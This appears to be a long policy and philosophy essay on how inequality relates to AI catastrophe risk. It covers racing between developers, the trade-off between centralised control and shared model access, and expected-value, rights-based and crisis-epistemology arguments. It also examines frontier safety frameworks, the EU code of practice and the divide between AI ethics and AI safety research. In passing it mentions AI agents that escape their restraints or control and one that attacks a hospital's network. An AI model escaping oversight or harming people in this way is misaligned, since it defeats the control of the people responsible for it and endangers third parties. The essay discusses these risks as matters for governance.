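Inequality could affect how carefully people test an AI system before they switch it on, since an owner who stands to gain more may skip more tests. But equality between developers can also be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that can move faster by taking less care. In the model, adding more teams can raise the chance of disaster because each team has more reason to neglect safety. A single developer with a secure lead has time to be careful, though it might not use it.

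How much a campaign against inequality could reduce the total risk depends on how much of that risk comes from inequality. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is 10 per cent, with 8 percentage points coming from technical failures that could happen in any society and 2 from inequality. Halving the risk from inequality would reduce the total only to 9 per cent. If inequality accounted for 8 points and technical failures for 2, the same halving would reduce it to 6 per cent. Nobody knows the real proportions, and people who think technical failure is the main danger will reasonably expect a fairer distribution of income to reduce the risk only a little.

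A fairer distribution of power could make an AI catastrophe less likely, because even a failure that begins with a technical mistake can depend on who could have stopped the work. If staff, inspectors or the public can halt a project that its owner wants to continue, one person's bad judgement is less likely to decide the outcome. This protection works only if the people who can halt the project are more cautious than the owner. On Jones's reasoning, poor voters who expect a large share of the gains might be less cautious.

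### Could safety controls concentrate power?

Measures against catastrophe could also make inequality worse. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for centralised control, like the rules on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring and strict limits on development. She thinks accumulative risks need many separate bodies that watch different parts of society and share what they find. She would combine the two approaches, but a strong central authority could come to dominate the other bodies.

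Centralised control of a dangerous technology can create lasting inequality, as it has with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five states as nuclear powers and bars all its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. It has probably helped to keep the number of nuclear states small. The five also promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but more than half a century later all of them still have their weapons. The Indian politician Jaswant Singh called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, after India, which never signed the treaty, had tested its own bombs. A treaty that let only a few countries or companies keep the most capable AI could entrench a similar inequality, and they would also gain economically every year.

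Surveillance presents the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues observe that AI could help governments find someone secretly making a pandemic virus, but that a totalitarian government could use the same system to find its opponents. South Africa's pass system shows how readily a state can use a register to control the people listed in it.

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most advanced AI among several parties and having governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier, so that nobody has sole control. But the more parties hold a dangerous model, the more chances it has to escape or be stolen. If each holder has an independent 2 per cent chance of losing it, the chance that at least one of ten holders will is 18 per cent. Keeping the system's files in one guarded place while letting several parties use and inspect it would partly resolve this conflict. Whoever guards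 the files could still cut the others off, so the others would need a way to stop the guard from running the system alone, such as separate keys without which it will not run.

Dividing oversight among several institutions does not guarantee protection either. Ministers, parliament and the courts could have stopped the Dutch tax office from ruining parents, but for years none of them did.

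## How should harm now be weighed against possible catastrophe?

Governments and foundations have to divide limited money between reducing harms that people already suffer and preventing a catastrophe that may never happen. To decide how to divide it, they need facts, but also a view about whose losses count most and whether some people have claims that no larger benefit can override.

### A sum that counts only people now alive

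Economists and many philosophers start with expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome of a choice by its probability and add up the results. Suppose a foundation can afford only one of two programmes. A health programme is certain to prevent harm equal to 10,000 deaths. A safety programme would slightly lower the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people now alive. The two are equally good if the safety programme lowers that chance by *x*, where:

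*x × 8 billion = 10,000*

This makes *x* 1.25 in a million. A safety programme that cut the risk from 5 per cent to 4.9998 per cent would therefore do more good than the health programme, even if future generations count for nothing.

The sum counts every death equally. On the priority view, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named in the 1990s, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike someone who wants equality for its own sake, someone who holds this view sees nothing good in making rich people poorer if nobody gains. Suppose everyone the health programme helps is among the world's worst-off people, and the foundation gives their deaths ten times the usual weight. The safety programme must then lower the risk by 12.5 in a million to do as much good.

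But extinction would kill badly-off people too. If a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, are equally badly off, their deaths also count ten times:

*x = (10 × 10,000) ÷ (10 × 800 million + 7.2 billion) ≈ 6.6 in a million*

A heavier weight would raise this figure, but never above 12.5 in a million, because the health programme saves 10,000 of the worst-off people and extinction would kill all 800 million of them. So in this example, priority for the worse off can change the answer by a factor of ten at most. This priority matters more if the catastrophe would mostly kill people who are better off, or if it would be less deadly than extinction.

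### Can anyone know that the risk has changed?

Researchers can test malaria nets by giving them to some villages before others and counting deaths, but they can't run such a test on extinction, so a claim to have lowered the risk by 1.25 in a million rests on judgement. Beard (2020) reviewed the methods for estimating existential risk and found that no single method was best, and that researchers often repeated figures from poor versions of a method when better ones existed.

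In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make such a judgement. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They think there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that this spending would prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise kill 5 billion people or more. That reduction in risk, 0.1 percentage points, is 800 times the figure in the foundation's calculation. They call their estimate plausible but do not claim to have shown that it is correct.

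A safety programme might also do harm. Research that makes AI more reliable could make it more profitable, and so encourage companies to build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose the foundation thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its programme lowers the risk by some amount and a 40 per cent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. To match the health programme on average, the safety programme must then change the risk by 6.25 in a million. If the chances are even, the expected benefit is zero, however many lives are at stake.

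So the answer depends much more on what the foundation can know about the safety programme than on how it weighs the poor against everyone else. The calculation favours a particular project if there is good reason to think it lowers the risk by even a few in a million, but the size of the possible disaster does not itself provide that reason.

### What people owe for the structures they take part in

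Expected value also doesn't account for who helped to cause a harm. By that standard, a firm that sells biased hiring software and a stranger should both spend money wherever it prevents the most harm. In Iris Marion Young's account of structural injustice, responsibility for changing an unjust structure falls on the people who take part in it, so the firm has a responsibility that the stranger may not share.

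In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young suggested that people deciding what to do about such a structure should consider how much power they have over it, how much they gain from it, what interest they have in changing it and whether they can act with others. Her list doesn't include how many lives they could save elsewhere. Similarly, an employer who owes a worker $5,000 in unpaid wages isn't free to give the money to a malaria charity instead, even if it would do more good there.

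Someone who favours expected value can reply that nearly everyone takes part in more unjust structures than they could work to change. A person who rents a flat, buys clothes and uses a phone must choose which of these structures to work on, and how much good each effort would do is a sensible test. Young's account allows this.

The people who build, finance and buy advanced AI also take part in the process that might lead to catastrophe. If competition between companies exposes everyone to a danger that no single company chose, then by Young's reasoning those people have a responsibility to change that process too. Her account gives people a special reason to deal with harms and dangers they help to produce, which wouldn't apply to an asteroid. It therefore doesn't rank present injustice above catastrophe. An AI company whose models discriminate and might also escape its control has to work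 on both problems, and can't excuse neglecting one by pointing to its spending on the other.

### Rights that limit the sum

Suppose a government could lower the chance of extinction by one in a million by imprisoning 1,000 innocent people for life. The expected gain is 8,000 lives, so the policy is justified if only the expected totals matter. Many philosophers think it would still be wrong because it violates the prisoners' rights. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called rights "side constraints" because they limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good.

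Some proposals for preventing catastrophe threaten rights. In a 2019 paper, Nick Bostrom asked how civilization could survive if almost anyone could make a weapon of mass destruction. He described a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials can send the police before a crime occurs. Cremer and Kemp warn that an aspiring autocrat could use such ideas to undermine democracy. Bostrom's scenario was hypothetical, but his paper also included advice for real policymakers.

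Most people who believe in rights accept that rights sometimes give way when enough lives depend on it. Even Nozick left open whether someone may violate a right to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". But that exception fits preventing a disaster that is otherwise almost certain much better than reducing a disaster's probability by one in a million. Rights also limit methods more than aims. A foundation violates nobody's rights by funding AI safety research instead of audits of hiring software, but a state would violate people's rights if it stopped hearing discrimination cases to save money for that research. People at risk have rights too, so a developer that exposes 8 billion people to a serious danger without asking them has to justify it to them, whatever benefits it expects.

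Some philosophers go further and refuse to add up different people's losses. They compare the strongest individual claim on each side. T. M. Scanlon is the best-known defender of this approach. On one version, the foundation should look at each person's chances. If the 10,000 people whom the health programme saves could be any of the 800 million worst-off, it improves each one's chance of survival by 12.5 in a million. Someone has a stronger claim to the safety programme only if it improves their chance by more than that. This gives a principled reason to favour present help when the two programmes are close. However, it also implies that a slightly larger benefit to one person can outweigh slightly smaller benefits to each of several billion, which few people will accept.

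### Crisis as an excuse

The objections so far concern the calculation itself, but Whyte (2020), in *Against Crisis Epistemology*, worries about what people do once they believe they face an emergency. Whyte, a philosopher at the University of Michigan who writes about indigenous peoples and climate change, argues that those who carry out colonialism have often defended it as a response to a crisis. They assume that the crisis is unprecedented, so they have little to learn from the past, and urgent, so questions of justice must wait.

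During the cold war, for example, the United States built dams that flooded the land of Seneca, Lakota and other indigenous peoples, arguing that it needed power and irrigation to withstand the Soviet Union. In the 1950s a dam in Oregon submerged Celilo Falls, a major fishery. A senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their donation, the "surrender of the only way of life which some of them knew", although they had not offered it.

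Whyte finds the same habit in responses to climate change. In the 1990s a Dutch foundation and the Ugandan wildlife authority planted eucalyptus trees at Mount Elgon in Uganda to offset emissions from power companies in the Netherlands. The authority violently evicted residents, and according to a report Whyte quotes, park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. Journalists have described the resettlement of indigenous communities from eroding American coasts as unprecedented, although the government had been moving indigenous communities since at least the nineteenth century. In 2020 a member of the climate group Extinction Rebellion told a reporter, "We don't have time to argue about social justice."

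A warning can be true even when people misuse it. Whyte's argument is about how people respond to crises, which he writes may be "real or perceived", and he doesn't deny that climate change is dangerous. He recommends what he calls coordination, which means preparing for constant change by building relationships of care, consent and reciprocity, and he says this is no less responsive to a serious crisis. But he also accepts that such relationships take a long time to develop and that ecological damage may happen before they do. This is a serious problem if the danger is only a few years away. For example, a government facing a fast-spreading virus may have to close an airport before it has earned anyone's trust.

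In Whyte's cases, the people who declared the emergency put the burden of the remedy on others. Responses to AI risk can be tested by whether they do the same. A surveillance system that watched mostly migrants would fail this test badly. A pause in building the most advanced AI would do better, because much of the burden would fall on the companies creating the danger, though people waiting for new medicines might also lose out. The claim that careful developers must hurry because reckless ones will otherwise win is also an appeal to urgency, and acting on it would expose everyone else to a risk for the sake of the developers' plan.

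Cremer and Kemp cite some evidence that emergency measures can backfire. In a study of natural disasters, more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Badly run governments may be more likely both to use such powers and to fail at rescue, so the study doesn't prove that the powers caused the deaths, but it is a reason not to assume that they save lives.

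### Is longtermism necessary?

The foundation's calculation shows that people can worry about AI catastrophe without relying on longtermism, the concern for people in the far future that critics often treat as the real reason for the worry. The world's median age is a little over 30, and people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If someone thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next decade, the expected loss is 80 million people who are already alive.

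Shulman and Thornley make this case with the method that American agencies use to judge safety rules. The US Department of Transportation values each death prevented at $7 million or more. A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people would kill at least five Americans in nine, so lowering its chance by 0.1 points would save about 181,500 American lives on average. They assume that the benefit comes after ten years and reduce its value by 7 per cent a year:

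*181,500 × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion*

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans alive today, which is more than the $400 billion cost. At most $10 billion of that cost is for AI. On the same assumptions, the AI spending would be worth it for living Americans if it cut the risk by as little as 0.002 percentage points.

AI safety spending compares less well with the best help for the world's poor. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. If that price held, $10 billion would save 2 million people. To save as many on average, the AI spending would have to cut the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.04 percentage points, which is 20 times as much. The price would surely rise long before spending on nets reached $10 billion. Still, the safety spending passes the American test so easily partly because an American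 agency will pay $7 million to prevent a death at home, far more than the $5,000 that could save a life elsewhere. AI safety can therefore be a bargain for a rich government even if a donor could do more good with the money elsewhere.

Bostrom reached a similar view of the living in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), long before the present debate. He considered someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of them lives long enough to benefit from settling space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each. He put this loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease, and called preventing extinction "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

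Leaving out future people can even favour taking the risk. In Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he supposes that AI far more capable than people could stop ageing and raise average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. Building it at once would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance *x* of killing everyone satisfies:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

The acceptable risk could be as high as 97 per cent, but if AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. Bostrom adds that giving priority to the worse off usually favours going faster, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. So the principle that critics use to put present harms first might also justify a larger gamble with everyone's lives. In his fuller models, however, the best choice is often to wait some years while safety research lowers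 the risk. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal timing for superintelligence* objected that the calculation ignores much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children or a world that doesn't end. The calculation also lets a planner accept the risk on other people's behalf.

### When future people change the answer

Counting future people changes the comparison enormously if there could be enough of them. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that the local group of galaxy clusters could support 10²³ people at a time, and that each second of delay in settling it would forgo more than 10 trillion lives. But he argued that safety matters far more than speed, because the galaxies will last for billions of years, and that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

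Even a future on Earth alone has this effect. In a later paper, Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, which comes to 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Cutting the risk by one in a trillion would then be worth as much as the foundation's health programme.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that creating happy people is good, but objects that this calculation assumes humanity will survive every other threat. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk could be no more than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent. People today may be able to lower that figure, but they can do little about the risk a million centuries from now.

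The table applies this point to the foundation's choice. It keeps Bostrom's figure of one billion people per century and varies the chance that humanity dies out in each later century.

| Who counts | Cut in extinction risk that matches the health programme |
|---|---|
| People now alive | 1.25 in a million |
| Future people too, with a 20% risk in every later century | 0.83 in a million |
| Future people too, with a 1% risk in every later century | 0.09 in a million |
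| Future people too, with a billion years guaranteed | 0.000001 in a million |

If the risk of extinction were 20 per cent per century, humanity would survive only four more centuries on average, so counting future people hardly changes the answer. Thorstad notes the odd consequence that the more dangerous someone thinks the world is, the less long-run benefit they should expect from removing one danger. He applied this to a proposed $250 billion programme against biological threats, and in many of his estimates it cost more per year of life saved than GiveWell's best charities.

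Longtermists can reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will later fall to almost nothing, perhaps because safe AI will help prevent other disasters. That would restore most of the enormous value, but it is a prediction about all future centuries, and nobody has much evidence for it. Others deny any duty to create happy lives, so for them the extra rows of the table don't matter.

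Counting only the living also protects against a problem that Cremer and Kemp raise, known as Pascal's mugging. A stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. If at most 8 billion lives are at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving everyone is worth less than a hundredth of a life. Longtermism has no such limit, so it can make very improbable scenarios look urgent.

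### Who should decide?

Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject a government that acted on the largest estimates of what is at stake, because it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation. They therefore want governments to spend what present citizens would pay for their own safety. Cremer and Kemp want citizens to play a more active part. They argue that no calculation can settle how much risk is acceptable, because people who agree about the odds may still want different futures. They would put proposals for reducing existential risk before citizens' assemblies and then seek wider public approval.

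They give three reasons. The future of humanity belongs to everyone, so excluding anyone's view needs a very good justification. Groups of people who think differently should also make fewer mistakes than a small group of similar experts. And ordinary citizens, who would bear the consequences, are unlikely to let a theorist sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of settling the galaxy. Their evidence is that democracies prevent famines, surveys find little public support for using nuclear weapons, and citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching action.

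The claim about mistakes is the weakest of these. It relies partly on a mathematical result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, and the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the result doesn't support such conclusions about real groups. An assembly may also know too little about a secret AI system to judge it. A cautious public can choose badly too, as when voters who fear nuclear power end up with more coal smoke. Majorities have often approved of injustice, so a vote can't replace the rights of the people it would harm.

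These objections don't defeat the argument from consent, since even a perfectly informed expert has no authority to gamble with other people's lives. But consent is hard to obtain on the scale that AI requires. If Americans held a fair assembly and then voted in a referendum to accept a 1 per cent chance of extinction in return for faster growth, they would also be accepting it for about 7.7 billion people who had no vote.

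## What would change if inequity shaped work on AI risk?

No country has voted on a gamble of this kind. The companies that build the most capable models mostly decide for themselves which dangers are acceptable, and many publish their rules as a frontier safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 developers with such a framework in March 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Lawmakers have begun to draw on these documents, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, so a harm the companies leave out may also be missing from the law.

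### Which harms can halt a model?

A framework usually has triggers that require the developer to add safeguards or stop, for example if tests show that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Silva and Oduro report that the frameworks have triggers for weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, but most have none for discrimination. They name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. Both companies treat discrimination as a serious risk, but neither has set a level of it that would halt a model.

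In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, written for NVIDIA, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) listed "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards of frontier models, alongside cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and manipulation. They suggested testing for it with two public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that look for biased language. The type of model determines whether an ethics committee must review it, although Silva and Oduro write that such discrimination leads to compulsory review. Any model with a wide range of undefined abilities needs the committee's approval even if tests find no bias, while a more limited model could discriminate without being reviewed by the committee.

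NVIDIA also scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

*risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (difficulty of detection + unpredictability)*

On NVIDIA's scale, a hiring model that often rejects good applicants from one group might get 4 for high frequency, 2 for permanent harm, 0.5 for gradual onset, 2 for a hidden fault and 1 for moderate unpredictability. Its score would be 4 × (2 + 0.5) × (2 + 1), or 30. A very unlikely plague that was sudden, permanent, hidden and random would score 1 × 4 × 4, or 16. The biased model is rated the greater risk because the formula leaves out how many people a hazard would hurt, and how badly. A company that wants to compare everyday harms with catastrophic ones needs a scale that includes the number of people hurt and the severity of the harm.

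Cohere (2025), which sells language models to businesses, was one of the two companies that included discrimination. It rated discrimination in summaries of job applicants' résumés as high in both likelihood and severity. But it considers a new model safe to release if tests show no significant decline from earlier versions, so a model as biased as the last one would pass. Cohere largely left out catastrophe. It declined to set thresholds for catastrophic abilities, arguing that the research behind them was immature. For instance, it said studies of biological weapons did not systematically compare language models with the internet. When it announced the framework, Cohere wrote that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

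A measure of discrimination could serve as a trigger. In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb that a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of another's. An employer that hires 50 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones fails this test, because the ratio is 70 per cent. A developer could refuse to sell a hiring product that failed. The rule is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model before release, because the same model may treat applicants fairly in one product and unfairly in another.

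### Europe's compromise

The European Union has tried to deal with both kinds of harm in one document. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which may pose "systemic risks". These include large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, society as a whole or fundamental rights, which in the EU include freedom from discrimination. On July 10, 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to meet these duties.

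Under the code, developers must always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. They must also identify other risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes this step as compiling a list from broad types of risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a developer that decides discrimination is a systemic risk of its model must test for it, judge whether the risk is acceptable and keep monitoring it after release. Otherwise, the developer does not have to take these steps. A sample framework by METR (2025) includes fundamental rights and concentration of power among the risks to review, so developers that want to cover them can copy it.

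This wording followed a long argument. The third draft, in March 2025, had put discrimination on an optional list. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the act itself lists harmful bias and discrimination as examples. Civil society groups complained in CDT's *Joint Letter CSO CoP* (2025) that rights appeared only "on an informational basis". The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen, argued that once a model qualifies as a systemic risk, its developer must deal with its effects on rights, even if no one has shown that they are exceptionally severe.

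The experts who led the drafting read the act more narrowly. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to apply the duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities", and said they had written for about 5 to 15 companies. Ordinary bias would mostly fall outside that definition, because older and weaker models discriminate too. The final code gives the critics part of what they wanted, since developers have to consider fundamental rights but don't have to test for discrimination.

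The narrow reading is reasonable if other rules cover what it leaves out. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Until then, Europeans lack some of the protection from biased systems that would justify the narrow reading.

### What tests on models miss

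Changing the list of harms would achieve little if researchers kept using the same tests. In their count of papers, Silva and Oduro also recorded the kinds of evidence each paper used, and found that safety researchers seldom study people or deployed systems.

| Evidence used | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
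| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics researchers also rely mostly on automated scores, which are cheap and easy to repeat. But an average score can hide how badly a model works for one group. Suppose a model correctly answers 96 per cent of a benchmark's 950 questions in standard English, but only 60 per cent of its 50 questions in a minority dialect. Its overall score is still 94.2 per cent.

It is also often unclear what a benchmark measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, more than half of which used a disputed definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition. This matters as much for dangerous abilities as for bias. A model that answers exam questions about viruses may or may not help a novice grow one. The direct way to find out is to give novices a harmless version of the task, some with the model and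 some without it.

Researchers who study a particular place can find failures that a general test would miss. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) describe how their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, studied regional elections in Germany and found that safeguards against election misinformation did not reliably recognise regional candidates. AlgorithmWatch also wants developers and public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, with advice from people it may affect.

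Audits of working systems can show who loses even when a system seems accurate, as the study of the hospital software did. Incident reports are good at catching dramatic events, such as a wrongful arrest or an agent that escapes its restraints, but a borrower rejected because of a noisy score usually has nothing to report, since she can't see that similar people got the loan. A regulator that relied on incident reports alone would therefore undercount the slow, statistical harms that worry researchers in AI ethics most.

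### Who takes part?

Someone has to choose which tests to run and what result is good enough. Branford and Kraft report that elite Western institutions created most of the popular question-answering benchmarks examined in one study, and that several of them contained too many questions about men and Western places. They consider this a structural injustice as Young defines the term, and one that McKeown would classify as avoidable.

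Governments have also been slow to include affected people. Before the 2023 British summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and rights groups, complained in an open letter that the organisers had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Kenya was the only African country among the ten founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes formed in November 2024.

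In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth summit in the series and the first in a developing country. One of its seven working groups dealt with safe and trusted AI, while others covered inclusion, access to computing and economic development. This agenda was much broader than Britain's and gave poorer countries more influence over what governments discussed, but no power over the leading companies, nearly all of which are American or Chinese.

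A broader agenda can also leave less time for severe dangers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the third summit, in Paris in 2025, a "missed opportunity" because it had paid too little attention to such dangers. The British open letter had used the same phrase for the opposite reason.

Participation is most useful where affected people know things the experts don't, such as how a benefits office really treats claimants. It is least useful for judging whether a model could help to design a virus, since the details are technical and publishing them could be dangerous. But a panel can still hear from experts in private and decide how much risk to accept. In the EU code's preamble, companies are only asked to recognise that involving "expert or lay representatives" is important, not to give them a vote.

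### How far apart are the two fields?

Some of these changes would require people in AI ethics and AI safety to work together, which they seldom do now. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. Half came from the two main AI ethics conferences, and half from an earlier collection of safety papers and the websites of 35 safety laboratories and researchers.

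They defined four ways in which a paper can relate to the other field. In radical confrontation, the writers try to discredit it. In disengagement, they don't address its arguments. In compartmentalised coexistence, they mention its concerns alongside their own but keep the two apart. In critical bridging, they face the disagreements openly and look for problems to solve together. A language model read each paper and scored how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. These were the results for the 3,536 papers whose full text was available:

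| Way of relating | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

In total, 95.4 per cent of the papers did not engage with the other field. This includes the 21 per cent of ethics papers and 34 per cent of safety papers that mention the other field only in passing. Most of this is probably ordinary specialisation rather than hostility, since someone measuring errors in face recognition has no particular reason to discuss runaway agents. The figures for the small categories are uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they had read the model's reasons, so the second check was not fully independent.

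The two fields nevertheless share many problems. Researchers in both want to know why a model gave a certain answer. Ethics researchers want a rejected applicant to be able to challenge the decision, and safety researchers want to detect hidden aims. Both groups also complain about unreliable benchmarks, undisclosed training data and weak governance. Their work overlaps most often on whose values an AI system should follow, and rarely on technical defences. About a fifth of disengaged papers dealt with making models robust against attack, but none of the 59 bridging papers did.

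Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five subjects for joint work:

- What a test of an AI system can and cannot establish.
- How safeguards interfere with one another. Methods that reduce toxic language, for example, have made models more biased against marginalised groups.
- Whether developers should let anyone download their models, which spreads power but makes misuse easier.
- What can go wrong when many AI systems interact. Only six of the papers that engaged with the other field covered this.
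- How public oversight could restrain a race between developers. Of the bridging papers, 13 of the 38 from safety discussed public oversight, but only one of the 21 from ethics.

Few people could do such work. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. They also traced the shortest chain of co-authors from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, were on 58 per cent of these chains.

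Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people, but much of this is true of any research network. When they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors, the top 1 per cent still carried 52.9 per cent of the chains. Half of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. The fields are divided, but less sharply than the headline figures suggest. To narrow the divide, Roytburg and Miller propose conferences that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, and benchmarks that test a model for both fairness and resistance to misuse.

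Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, are less hopeful. They argue that real dialogue is impossible as long as longtermists let preventing extinction override everything else. They may be right about setting priorities, but people who disagree about the far future can still inspect the same model.

### Rules that would serve both

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by December 4, 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Schiff's bill would also require approval before an advanced model is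 released. Trahan's sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Outsiders who investigate either bias or catastrophic risk often lack access. Obermeyer's team depended on a hospital's records, and Anthropic limited what METR could publish. Evaluators with legal access could look for both kinds of problem if their mandate covers both, but a power to block "dangerous" models may not extend to biased ones.

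The same draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As with disparate impact, a company could be responsible for harm it did not mean to cause. The draft would presumably cover an agent that attacks a hospital's network, but it might not cover a model that ranks job applicants unfairly, since a court could decide that the employer acted and the model's ranking was only advice. Lawmakers who want to cover both cases should state that in the law.

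Incident reporting has a similar gap. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents, but a wrongful arrest after a face recognition match would not count. A shared register could cover both kinds of incident with different deadlines, such as hours to notify officials of an escaped AI agent and weeks for a biased product.

### The case for a narrow definition

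Many people who work on catastrophic risk would welcome outside audits but still not want the definition of AI safety to include discrimination. Their main worry is that a broader definition would dilute work on severe dangers. Suppose an institute has 20 evaluators and four severe dangers to study, with five people on each. If it adds six other harms and divides its staff evenly, each danger gets two people. The split is unlikely to stay even, because common harms produce complaints, lawsuits and data every week, while a catastrophe produces none of these until it happens. Officials who need to show results will gradually shift staff to the common harms.

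The triggers for halting development might also weaken. Nearly every model shows some bias in some test, so a rule that halted development at any sign of bias would stop nearly every release. Developers would ask for a looser rule, get used to negotiating, and might then expect the same flexibility in rules about weapons. Halting a new model could keep a dangerous new ability out of the world, but it would do little about discrimination if companies kept using an older model that was just as biased.

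Work on AI risk could also lose Republican support if inequity shaped it. American conservatives have attacked work on bias as ideological, and the Trump administration has cut it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, who might not support a version that also restored protections against disparate impact. Both parties could support efforts to prevent an engineered plague, as long as neither sees them as part of the other's programme.

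AI policy also can't solve many of the problems that a wider definition of AI risk would include. Credit scores differ between groups partly because of where people grew up, and safety tests won't change that. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint among engineers that calls for justice are often too vague to turn into changes to a model. An institute responsible for reducing inequality in general would fail at much of its work, and might lose its authority over the things it could control.

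The objection about triggers is the most convincing, but it is a better argument for treating harms differently than for leaving discrimination out. A developer could have to halt work on a model that helps make weapons, and to test for discrimination, disclose it and fix it. Dilution is mostly a budget problem, and separate teams with protected funds would prevent much of it.

The political argument has a poor record so far, because a narrow definition did not protect AI safety from the American cuts, which hit fairness too. A programme that ignores everyday harms may also have fewer supporters, since American voters respond better to warnings about jobs and children than about extinction. Developers also can't leave every problem of bias to someone else, because their own safeguards cause some of them. When a filter wrongly flags African American English as toxic, the safety measure itself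 is faulty, and the people who built it are best placed to fix it.

### Two fields, both funded

Another possibility is to keep the fields separate and fund both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that bridging them could sometimes weaken governance, and that separate groups can pursue different ideas without agreeing. Governments already divide work this way in aviation, where one agency inspects aircraft and another investigates airlines that discriminate against staff, and few people would want to merge the two.

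However, separating the two fields may lead researchers to reinvent methods that the other field has already developed, and may leave nobody in charge of problems that lie between them, such as the biased filters. Separation also works only if both sides have money and legal powers, and today the two fields are far from equally funded. Britain's decision to leave bias to other bodies would have mattered less if one of them had gained the staff and authority to take it on.
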